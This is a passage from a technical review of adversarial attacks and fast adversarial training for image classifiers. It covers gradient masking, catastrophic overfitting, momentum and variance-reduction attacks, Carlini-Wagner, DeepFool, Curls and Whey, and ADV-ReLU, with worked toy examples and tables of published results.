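Without the bracket, the slope is 1, so FGSM moves to δ = 0.5, where the margin is 0.3 and the network misclassifies the input. The bracket changes the slope to −2, but only between −0.01 and 0.01. FGSM now moves to δ = −0.5, where the margin is −0.7 and the network classifies the input correctly. Adding the two units therefore greatly lowers the loss on FGSM examples but barely improves robustness, because the adversarial example at δ = 0.5 still exists, with a margin of 0.24.

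This is gradient masking, in which the network is still weak but its gradient no longer shows the attacker where. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss of the adversarially trained Inception v3 and found sharp bends of this kind close to the images. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterated attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network's gradient had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network, so this differs from the vanishing gradients of very confident networks.

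An evaluator can check whether a network's own gradient produces weak FGSM examples by comparing them with examples transferred from another network. One-step examples from an undefended Inception v4 caused a 36.3% error rate on the adversarially trained network, while examples from that network's own gradient caused only 26.6%. Its examples were also weaker against the undefended Inception v3, where they caused a 36.4% error rate, compared with 43.8% for examples from Inception v4. The adversarially trained network therefore resisted FGSM at least partly because its gradient produced weak examples.

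### A random step for the attacker

If the misleading bends lie close to the image, an attacker can step away from the image before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues proposed this as R+FGSM:

x′ = x + α·sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α)·sign(∇L(x′, y))

The attack still computes only one gradient, and the two moves together stay within ε. In the one-pixel example with α = 0.25, the random step lands at 0.25 or −0.25. The slope is 1 at both points, so the second move adds 0.25 and ends either at 0.5, where the network makes an error, or back at 0. The basic iterative method would do worse, because with steps of 0.1 it would alternate between 0 and −0.1 forever. PGD from a random start would succeed about 89% of the time.

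On the adversarially trained Inception v3, adding a random step before the least-likely-class step raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps reached 58.3%, so near the image, a random direction helped the attacker more than the gradient did. On the undefended network, where the gradient was informative, two gradient steps did better, with an error rate of 86.3% compared with 80.0% for the random step followed by a gradient step.

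Training on R+FGSM did not fix the defence. An MNIST network trained this way correctly classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples but only 18.0% of 20-step PGD examples. Tramèr and colleagues tried adding training examples made on other, fixed networks, so that training could not affect the strength of those examples. This reduced errors under transferred attacks, but the networks were still vulnerable to iterated attacks computed from their own weights.

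### Fast adversarial training

By 2018 the natural conclusion was that robust training needs PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that a different random start makes one step enough. They draw δ₀ uniformly from the whole ℓ∞ box, take one large step, and clip:

δ = clip(δ₀ + α·sign(∇L(x + δ₀, y)))

Tramèr and colleagues had started only from points where every pixel changes by exactly α, then taken a smaller step. Over ten MNIST runs at ε = 0.3, their version averaged 34.6% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Wong and colleagues' version averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation below one point.

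On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they tested each network with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
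| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

This was a real reversal, but the paper's phrase "as effective as PGD-based training" is generous given the gap of 4.6 points. Mądry and colleagues' original PGD training would have taken 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Most of the reduction in training time came from general techniques that Wong and colleagues used, namely lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and falls over training. The single step made training between five and six times faster.

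Gradient masking could also have caused PGD to miss adversarial examples. To rule that out in a small case, Wong and colleagues computed the exact robust accuracy of MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. It was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. During training, the network becomes moderately robust, and then within a few epochs its accuracy under PGD falls to zero while its accuracy under FGSM rises. Stopping training just before the collapse preserves some robustness. A network trained this way, with FGSM started from the original image, had 38.86% accuracy under PGD.

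Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded one such collapse in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, FGSM had worked very well for training, and the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the average loss under FGSM by more than 5%.

They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear in the box, in which case FGSM is exact, and close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. During the collapse, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

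A network with only four convolutional filters collapsed in the same way because one filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. On a clean image, most of that filter's ReLUs were off. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the input gradient completely. Setting the filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the researchers could not identify particular filters responsible.

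Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helps because it exposes the network to more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD training perturbation to a corner of the box, which removes the variety, and robust accuracy stayed at about 50%. They argue instead that clipping after a random start shortens the perturbation, and that the linear approximation is better over a shorter distance. With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, the perturbation's typical length matches that of a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Training with that plain step reached 45.35% robust accuracy, against 45.60% with the random start (both with early stopping).

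If that is right, a random start should only postpone the problem. That happened on CIFAR-10, where training with a random start still collapsed to 0% at ε = 10/255.

Their remedy, GradAlign, penalises low alignment directly. It adds a multiple of the following term to the training loss, with η drawn at random from the box:

1 − cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y))

| Training method, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 16/255 |
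|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets, which is good evidence that local non-linearity is central to it. But it made training about three times slower than plain FGSM because it requires differentiating through a gradient. At 8/255, training with two-step PGD gave slightly more robustness than GradAlign. The ImageNet results didn't fit the pattern well. At 6/255, plain FGSM training kept 20.6% robust accuracy, while the version with a random start collapsed to 0.1%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat those runs with other random seeds.

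### Has anyone solved it?

Several methods now avoid the collapse in most runs at the usual budget, and the best of them match PGD training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same networks and training schedule. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 for some of them and for a later method by Pan. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

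| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 min |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 min |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 min |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 min |
| Pan | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 min |

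NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. LIET, from 2025, removes label information during training. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights. PGD without weight averaging scored 44.33% on CIFAR-10, but the one-step methods used averaging, so the fair comparison is with the last row.

Reliability is a weaker point for these methods. NuAT did well on CIFAR-10 but badly on the harder datasets. Another method, ELLE, averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The benchmark tests the weights that did best on validation images, which can hide a collapse later in training. Plain FGSM training scores 37.28% when tested this way.

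Pan developed his method by studying the collapse closely. He saved the weights of a plain FGSM run every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, even as clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Pan then followed a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and found that the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by about three quarters. Minimizing the loss therefore does almost nothing to reverse the change.

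The fix is to reset the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 points below its best. Pan combined this with a one-step method that penalises differences between clean and perturbed outputs. That method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs on its own and in none with the resets. On the other two datasets no reset occurred, so the gains there come from the underlying method.

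There is no agreed explanation of why the weights drift this way. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a planted trigger pattern instead of the image. The perturbation would be the trigger, which resembles label leaking. N-FGSM, a 2022 method, poses a difficulty for the short-perturbation account. According to *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), it prevents the collapse with stronger noise and no clipping, which should make perturbations longer. Both accounts may well be compatible with Pan's, which is more about the path the weights take than about what the network learns.

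*SORA* (2026) describes the collapse as more common in one-step training but not confined to it. Two-step PGD training also collapsed at 16/255.

Pan acknowledges that the prevention may be unreliable, since four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. Resetting also fails with plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts there too. In one run of the underlying method, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the validation images while robustness on the test images disappeared, and Pan knows of no validation measure that would have detected this.

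## How do momentum and smallest-perturbation attacks reuse the same gradient?

Besides FGSM and I-FGSM, Liu and colleagues inserted ADV-ReLU into MI-FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack, and Curls and Whey, which all use the ordinary input gradient. MI-FGSM adds up the gradients from successive steps, mainly so that its adversarial examples also fool networks other than the one it attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack and Curls and Whey use the gradient to look for the smallest change that causes an error.

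### Strong attacks can transfer badly

When adversarial examples have to transfer from a substitute network, a stronger attack on the substitute isn't always a better choice. Dong and colleagues made examples on Inception v3 with ε = 16 out of 255, using ten steps for the iterative attacks, and tested them on that network and six others. All seven networks had classified the 1,000 original images correctly. These are some of the success rates:

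| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 15.1% |

Taking ten steps instead of one made the attack succeed every time on Inception v3 but less often on every other network. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting. With more steps, I-FGSM reaches a maximum of the loss that depends on peculiarities of one network, much as a model can memorise its training data.

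An attack's white-box strength is a poor guide to how well its examples transfer to other models. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) tested examples made on ResNet-34 at ε = 8/255 against Inception v3. PGD's examples fooled it 20.5% of the time, AutoAttack's 20.7%, and MI-FGSM's 36.8%.

This trade-off does not always hold. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) compared FGSM with a five-step attack on several ImageNet networks. From DenseNet-121 to the similar DenseNet-161, the five-step examples transferred 73.6% of the time and the FGSM examples 38.5%. From VGG-13 to ResNet-18, which has a different design, the five-step examples transferred less often than the FGSM examples, at 26.8% compared with 35.5%. Extra steps therefore seem to help transfer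 between similar networks but can reduce it between dissimilar ones.

Transfer can also work much better in one direction than the other. Five-step examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, but those made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. The similarity of the networks' decision boundaries, which researchers often use to explain transfer, can't fully explain this gap because similarity is the same in both directions.

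### MI-FGSM

MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, keeps a running total g of the gradients. It starts at the original input with g₀ = 0 and repeats two updates:

g_{t+1} = μ·g_t + ∇ₓL(x_t, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α·sign(g_{t+1}), with α = ε/T

The decay factor μ sets how much earlier gradients count. With μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM, and with μ = 1 every past gradient counts equally. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2, and attacks made on Inception v3 transferred best when μ was around 1.

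Dividing by the ℓ1 norm stops a few large gradients from dominating the total. The cross-entropy gradient scales with the probability of the wrong class. On the two-unit network, that probability rises from 0.047 at the start to 0.56 at a margin of 0.25, so without the division, later gradients would contribute far more to the total than earlier ones.

Momentum matters most for pixels whose derivative keeps changing sign. Suppose a pixel's entry in the normalised gradient alternates between 3 and −1, in some small unit. I-FGSM moves the pixel alternately up and down, so after ten steps it is back at its original value. With μ = 1, the running total of these entries is 3, 2, 5, 4, 7 and so on, which is always positive, so MI-FGSM moves the pixel up at every step until its total change reaches ε.

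The same inertia slows the attack when a direction really has reversed. On version A, with steps of 0.1, the running total for x₂ is −1 after two steps. The second unit then switches on and the gradient becomes (7, 2), but after normalisation each new gradient adds only 2/9 to the total for x₂. With μ = 1, MI-FGSM therefore keeps lowering x₂ and reaches (0.5, −0.5), the point where FGSM failed, after five steps. If it continues with clipping, x₂ starts to rise at step 7 and the attack succeeds at step 11, whereas I-FGSM succeeded at step 5. Momentum doesn't help on version B either, because every gradient along the path is (1, −1).

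Attacking several networks at once improves transfer further. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, computed one loss from the average, and tested the resulting examples on a fourth network. When the fourth was Inception v3, FGSM succeeded 45.7% of the time, I-FGSM 72.1% and MI-FGSM 87.9%. Averaging the logits transferred better than averaging the probabilities or the losses in all their tests. They won both the untargeted and the targeted attack competitions at NIPS 2017 using MI-FGSM on ensembles.

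### Better direction or longer perturbation?

Momentum helps attacks transfer between networks, but the reason is less clear. Dong and colleagues found that successive perturbations point in more similar directions with momentum than without it. They suggest that this steadier direction carries the attack past small regions where only one network makes an error. They also note that a steadier direction takes more pixels to the edge of the ℓ∞ budget, which gives the perturbation a larger ℓ2 norm, and that this may help by itself.

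The experiments with an ℓ2 budget don't distinguish between the two explanations. Momentum improved transfer there too, but every step had length ε/T, so a path that kept turning ended closer to the original image than a straight one.

Results in *Curls & Whey* (Shi, Wang and Han, 2019) point towards the second explanation. Shi and colleagues measured how large an ℓ2 perturbation each attack needed to fool a different network, instead of counting successes at a fixed budget. I-FGSM needed a smaller median perturbation than MI-FGSM for 22 of the 24 pairs of substitute and target networks in their tables. They removed the sign function and used the target network's outputs to search for the right budget, so this isn't a clean test of the original attacks. But the results suggest that much of momentum's advantage at a fixed ℓ∞ budget comes from using more of that budget.

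### Averaging over noisy copies

Wu and colleagues blame poor transfer on small-scale noise in the gradient. Their method, the variance-reduced iterative gradient sign method (vr-IGSM), averages the gradient over m noisy copies of the current image:

G_t = (1/m)·Σ ∇ₓL(x_t + ξ_i, y)

Each ξ_i is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The attack then takes an ordinary step along sign(G_t). The average G_t estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, whose value at each point is the average of the original loss around that point. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) proves that the noise smooths both the gradient and the second derivatives.

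Wu and colleagues tested whether averaging keeps the part of the gradient that transfers between models. They split ResNet-34's gradient at one image into the averaged direction and the remainder at right angles to it. A small step along either part fooled ResNet-34. A small step along the averaged direction also fooled DenseNet-121, but even a large step along the remainder did not.

They then gave both attacks 100 gradient computations per image, at ε = 15 out of 255. I-FGSM took 100 steps, and vr-IGSM took five steps with 20 noisy copies each. Switching from I-FGSM to vr-IGSM raised the success rate from 50.1% to 80.6% when examples made on DenseNet-121 were tested on ResNet-152, and from 24.1% to 49.2% when examples made on VGG-13 were tested on DenseNet-121.

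The comparison with momentum was less even, because the attacks with averaging computed 20 times as many gradients over the same five steps. When transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-18, momentum alone reached 72.7%, averaging alone reached 84.5%, and the two together reached 91.1%.

The examples also survived rotation, blur, added noise and JPEG compression better than ordinary ones, although only noise was used in making them. This helps an attacker who wants to print an image, because Kurakin and colleagues had found that iterative perturbations were fragile when printed.

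Averaging can also solve version B of the two-unit network, where I-FGSM fails from the usual start. Noise with σ = 0.1 around (0, 0) switches on the second unit in about a quarter of the copies. In those copies the gradient of the margin is (4, 5) instead of (1, −1), so the average is about (1.75, 0.51). Because the entry for x₂ is now positive, the first step goes to (0.1, 0.1), where the second unit is on, and the attack reaches an error at its fourth step. If σ is below about 0.07, too few copies switch the unit on, so the entry for x₂ stays negative and the attack moves x₂ the wrong way.

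Noise can therefore reveal what an inactive unit would contribute, which ADV-ReLU is designed to recover from a single backward pass. In a white-box attack on an ordinary image network, however, averaging over noise usually makes the attack weaker overall. In seven of the eight such tests that Shi and colleagues ran, vr-IGSM needed a larger median perturbation than I-FGSM.

### Later momentum attacks

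NI-FGSM uses Nesterov momentum, a method from optimisation. It computes the gradient at x_t + α·μ·g_t, roughly where the running total will move the attack next, so the attack can adjust for a change in the gradient one step earlier.

Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, combined momentum with averaging. At each step, their method samples 20 random points around the current image and computes

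v = (average gradient at the sampled points) − (gradient at the image itself)

At the next step, variance tuning adds v to the new gradient, normalises the sum and adds it to the total. Wang and He call v the gradient variance, though it is a difference between gradients, not a statistical variance. If the gradient changes little between steps, the new gradient nearly cancels the one subtracted in v, leaving roughly the average over the neighbourhood. Variance tuning is then much like vr-IGSM with momentum, except that the average is one step old. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports the objection that a correction from the previous step may not suit the current one.

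Examples made on Inception v3 at ε = 16 gave these success rates:

| Attack | Inception v4 | ResNet-101 | Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 43.6% | 35.7% | 13.1% |
| NI-FGSM | 51.7% | 41.3% | 13.5% |
| MI-FGSM with variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) | 71.7% | 60.2% | 32.8% |
| NI-FGSM with variance tuning (VNI-FGSM) | 76.5% | 66.0% | 35.0% |

All four attacks fooled Inception v3 itself every time. Variance tuning brought most of the gain, but it needs about 21 gradients per step, compared with one for plain momentum.

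Tao and colleagues replaced the sign function instead. Their method, AdaMI, keeps the running total g from MI-FGSM and also tracks v, a moving average of its square for each pixel:

v_{t+1} = β·v_t + (1 − β)·g_{t+1}²

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α·g_{t+1} / √v_{t+1})

With β = 0, the fraction is g/|g|, the sign of g, so the attack is MI-FGSM again. With a larger β, a pixel takes a smaller step when its total g shrinks. Suppose β = 0.5, v has settled at 1, and g drops from 1 to 0.1. The new v is 0.505 and the step is 0.14α, whereas a sign step would still be α.

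The gains are small. For examples made on ResNet-34, the change raised MI-FGSM's success rate on Inception v3 from 36.8% to 38.4%, or 16 more images out of 1,000. It raised the success rate of NCS, a much stronger momentum attack, from 62.8% to 64.5%. The improvement appeared on nearly all the networks tested, so it is probably real, but the images also became slightly less natural. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of images departs statistically from the originals, rose from 30.3 to 34.6 for MI-FGSM and from 60.7 to 63.5 for NCS.

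Tao and colleagues also prove that a version of AdaMI with shrinking steps and fading momentum approaches the highest loss in the budget if the loss is concave, meaning it curves downward everywhere like a dome. They consider this assumption reasonable because the budget is small. The assumption is hard to reconcile with the results of Mądry and colleagues, whose 100,000 random starts ended at many separate maxima within budgets of similar size.

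*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), which compares many attacks under the same conditions, found that several later gradient-based methods did no better than the variance-tuning attack VMI-FGSM, and attributes this to unfair comparisons in earlier papers. I-FGSM transferred worst in its tests. MEF, which searches for adversarial examples in flat regions of the loss, did best, followed by PGN, which approximates the second derivatives.

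### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The attacks so far fix the budget and raise the loss. Carlini and Wagner went back to the smallest-change problem of Szegedy and colleagues. For a target label t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·f(x′), where f(x′) = max(highest other logit − z_t, −κ)

With κ = 0, f is positive until the target has the highest logit and zero afterwards. Once f is zero, only the first term matters, so the optimiser starts shrinking the perturbation. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target's logit leads by κ, which produces larger changes that are more likely to transfer.

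Szegedy and colleagues used cross-entropy in place of f. Carlini and Wagner found that its gradient was typically around 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example, more than 500,000 times larger. A constant c large enough to move the attack away from the original image is therefore far too large near the adversarial example, where the size of the change has almost no effect on the optimisation. On MNIST with random targets, cross-entropy produced perturbations with a mean ℓ2 norm of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit difference.

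The attack also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner do this with a change of variables:

x′ = ½·(tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the optimiser can choose any w and still get a valid image. Carlini and Wagner worried that clipping after each step would interfere with optimisers that use momentum, but in the same MNIST comparison clipping gave 3.41, slightly better than the 3.47 with tanh.

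The attack uses binary search to find the smallest constant c that works. For a single pixel with f = max(1 − 2δ, 0), the smallest successful change is 0.5, and the attack minimises δ² + c·f. With c = 0.4, the minimum is at δ = 0.4, which is too small to change the answer. With c = 0.5 or more, the minimum is at exactly 0.5. In a real network, a large c makes the first steps follow f almost alone, which can lead towards a distant solution. When Carlini and Wagner compared losses, they tried 20 values of c for each image and ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each value, although 1,000 were usually almost as good.

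With all this computation, the attack found much smaller perturbations than earlier ones. On Inception v3, their mean ℓ2 norm was 0.32 for the easiest of 100 sampled targets and 0.96 for a random target. The attack also succeeded every time against defensive distillation, where earlier attacks had succeeded 0.5% of the time. This defence makes a network so confident that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero.

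### DeepFool

DeepFool is a faster way to look for a small ℓ2 change. It treats the network as linear, works out the shortest step to the nearest boundary between classes, takes that step, and repeats from the new point until the network makes an error. For two classes with margin m and margin gradient g, the step is

δ = −m·g / ‖g‖₂²

DeepFool's mean perturbation on Inception v3 was 0.91, compared with the 0.32 above. The two-unit network shows how DeepFool can overshoot. At the start of version A, m = −3 and g = (1, −1), so the step is (1.5, −1.5), with an ℓ2 length of 2.12. The second unit switches on during this step, the margin reaches 4.05 and DeepFool stops. With no limit on the inputs, the smallest change that reaches the boundary is (0.46, 0.13), with a length of 0.47.

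### Scoring FGSM by its smallest success

An attacker can turn any fixed-budget attack into a smallest-change attack by searching over the budget. For their comparison, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε at which FGSM succeeds on each image, and did the same for I-FGSM with its step fixed at 1/256.

In the ℓ∞ norm, this simple search with I-FGSM sometimes matched or beat Carlini and Wagner's attack. With the easiest target on Inception v3, both found perturbations averaging 0.004. On CIFAR-10, I-FGSM averaged 0.0078 and their attack 0.0092. I-FGSM did worse on harder targets, averaging 0.03 for the least likely ImageNet class, compared with 0.01 for their attack. FGSM with a random ImageNet target succeeded only 2% of the time at any ε. The average perturbations leave out failed attacks, so they are only meaningful alongside a success rate.

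Dong and colleagues found that FGSM's white-box success rate falls when ε becomes large, so FGSM may fool the model on an image at a small ε but fail at a larger one. A binary search for the smallest successful ε can therefore miss it, and scanning upwards from zero is safer.

On version A, FGSM failed at ε = 0.5, but it succeeds once ε passes 0.69. Its perturbation then has an ℓ2 length of 0.98, about twice the smallest possible. On version B, ε has to pass 1.5, which gives a length of 2.12, almost four times the smallest possible length of 0.54. A better gradient would shorten the perturbation even though FGSM still takes only one step.

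Liu and colleagues use this kind of score for ADV-ReLU. They search for a suitable step size for FGSM because a fixed one would hide nearly all the difference between two gradients. For the other attacks they allow 100 iterations with a step of 0.001 and a nominal budget of 0.1. Without ADV-ReLU, the mean ℓ2 norms on Inception v3 were:

| Attack | Mean ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 26.60 |
| I-FGSM | 1.03 |
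| MI-FGSM | 1.14 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.81 |
| Curls and Whey | 0.60 |

An Inception v3 input of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so one sign step of 0.001 has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.52. I-FGSM's mean perturbation is equivalent to only two such steps, far inside the nominal budget. MI-FGSM's perturbations are slightly larger, as expected given its momentum.

Mean perturbations can be misleading, especially for FGSM. In Shi and colleagues' white-box test on ResNet-101, FGSM had a median perturbation of 0.32 and a mean of 3.98, while I-FGSM had a median of 0.20 and a mean of 0.41. A small number of images with huge perturbations evidently dominate the FGSM mean. A new gradient that helps only on those images could greatly lower the mean without changing the perturbation for a typical image. This matters because ADV-ReLU's largest reductions are for FGSM.

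### Curls and Whey

Shi and colleagues designed Curls and Whey for an attacker who computes gradients on a substitute network but can also query the target. The first stage, Curls, runs two paths from the original image:

1. One path climbs the substitute's loss, as I-FGSM does.
2. The other path first goes *down* the substitute's loss. Once the target's loss starts to rise, it turns and climbs.
3. Both paths add random noise before computing each gradient, and both lean towards the average direction of the adversarial examples found so far.
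4. The attack keeps the shorter successful perturbation and then does a binary search along the straight line back to the original image.

Although an attacker aims to raise the loss, lowering it first may help. The loss may rise slowly from the original image but steeply from a point nearby, so the detour can lead to a closer part of the boundary.

The second stage, Whey, trims the result without using gradients. It groups the changed pixels by the size of their change and halves the changes in one group at a time, starting with the largest changes. It then repeatedly sets a random 1% of the changes to zero. After each trim, it queries the target network and undoes the trim if the network classifies the image correctly again.

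Trimming appears to matter more than the unusual path. With Inception-ResNet v2 as the substitute and Inception v3 as the target, the two paths alone gave a median ℓ2 norm of 1.31, almost the same as the 1.33 for I-FGSM in the main comparison. The binary search reduced the norm to 1.11, group halving reduced it to 0.94, and random trimming reduced it to 0.84.

For attacks transferred from one network to another, Shi and colleagues report perturbations 20% to 30% smaller than those of earlier methods in most cases, with about the same number of queries. In white-box attacks, I-FGSM had the smaller median perturbation in six of eight tests, which they attribute to the noise they add to the gradient.

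Liu and colleagues, in contrast, found Curls and Whey clearly better than I-FGSM in white-box attacks. This is likely in part because their I-FGSM formula keeps the sign function, which Shi and colleagues removed because they were measuring ℓ2 norms. A sign step changes every pixel by the same amount, which is wasteful under an ℓ2 measure, so the trimming in Curls and Whey can remove much of the perturbation.

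### Changing as few values as possible

Recent work has extended the smallest-change problem to the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many numbers in the input change and ignores by how much. The count has no useful gradient, since it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value moves. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replace it with a smooth approximation:

‖δ‖₀ ≈ Σ δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001

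A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack minimizes the sum of these values together with a logit difference like Carlini and Wagner's. After each step, it sets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the network misclassifies the input and lowers it while the network classifies the input correctly. Adjusting the threshold replaces the search over c, so a single run is enough.

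σ-zero led its designers' 2025 comparison with 11 other attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it needed to change a median of 11 of the 3,072 input values, while the best competitor needed 16 and took about six times as long. This ranking applies only to ℓ0. An attack that changes 11 values drastically may do poorly in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, and Cinà and colleagues did not rank attacks by those measures.

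## What does ADV-ReLU change in the gradient, and how much does it gain?

ADV-ReLU changes the derivative of a small share of the ReLU units during the backward pass. The forward pass, the weights, the loss and the base attack's rule for moving the input stay the same. The backward pass produces a slightly different vector at the input, which the base attack uses in place of the ordinary gradient.

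Liu and colleagues argue that ReLUs near zero widen the gap between the change in loss that the gradient predicts and the change that a real step produces. The attack then follows a worse direction and needs a larger perturbation. They describe two ways this happens, wrong blocking and over-transmission.

### Where the derivative misjudges a step

Let u be a ReLU's input and g its inherited gradient. The attacker wants to raise the loss, so the unit's output should rise when g is positive and fall when g is negative. Suppose a step moves u a distance d in the desired direction.

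Wrong blocking affects an inactive ReLU with a positive g. Its derivative is 0, so the gradient predicts no gain from raising u. But the output starts to rise once u passes zero, and the step actually gains about

g·(d − |u|), if d is larger than |u|

In version B of the two-unit network, the second unit has u = −0.15 and inherits a gradient of 3 from the margin. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) raises u by 1.5 to 1.35, which adds 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 to the margin. The ordinary gradient omits this increase because the ReLU's derivative is zero at u = −0.15.

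Over-transmission affects an active ReLU with a negative g. The ReLU's derivative is 1, so the gradient predicts a gain of |g|·d from lowering u by d. But the output can't go below zero, which limits the gain to |g|·u. When d is larger than u, the prediction is too high by |g|·(d − u). For example, if a unit at 0.02 has an outgoing weight of −3, the gradient predicts that lowering u by 0.5 will add 1.5 to the margin, but it can add at most 0.06.

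The size of the error is therefore |g|·(d − |u|) in both cases. It is largest for units that are close to zero and have a large inherited gradient. The other two combinations of signs cause no such problem:

| Input u | Inherited gradient g | Ordinary derivative | ADV-ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Positive | 0 | May change it to 1 (wrong blocking) |
| Below 0 | Negative | 0 | Keeps it, since the output can't fall further |
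| Above 0 | Positive | 1 | Keeps it, since the output is free to rise |
| Above 0 | Negative | 1 | May change it to 0 (over-transmission) |

A third small network shows how over-transmission can make FGSM fail:

m = ReLU(1 + x₁ − x₂) − 3·ReLU(0.02 + x₁ + 2x₂) − 1.5 (version C)

At (0, 0) the margin is −0.56 and its gradient is (1, −1) − 3·(1, 2) = (−2, −7). With ε = 0.5, FGSM moves to (−0.5, −0.5). Under the linear approximation, the margin would rise by 4.5, but it rises by only 0.06, because the first unit's output stays at 1 and the second unit's output falls only from 0.02 to zero. The margin is now −0.5, so the network still classifies the input correctly.

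Without the second unit's contribution, the gradient would be (1, −1) and FGSM would move to (0.5, −0.5). The second unit is off there too, so the attack still gains the 0.06. The first unit's output rises to 2, which makes the margin 0.5, and the network misclassifies the input.

An iterative attack largely recovers from over-transmission by itself. On version C, the first step of I-FGSM with α = 0.1 goes to (−0.1, −0.1) and switches the second unit off. From then on the gradient is (1, −1), and the attack succeeds at step 4. If the second unit's derivative were set to 0 from the start, the attack would succeed at step 3, with a perturbation about 5% shorter. Wrong blocking can do more damage because the blocked unit may never switch on, and then recomputing the gradient doesn't help. This happened to I-FGSM on version B.

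### How ADV-ReLU chooses the units

To correct wrong blocking, ADV-ReLU does the following when the backward pass reaches a layer of ReLUs:

1. It takes the units with u below zero and g above zero.
2. It gives each of them the score c·u + g, where c is a positive constant.
3. It ranks the units by score and selects a share s from the top. Liu and colleagues call s the sort rate.
4. It sets the derivative of the selected units to 1, so that they pass their inherited gradient back.

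For over-transmission, the candidates are the units with u above zero and g below zero. The score is −(c·u + g), and the selected units get a derivative of 0. A change near the output also affects the gradients that units in earlier layers inherit through the backward pass.

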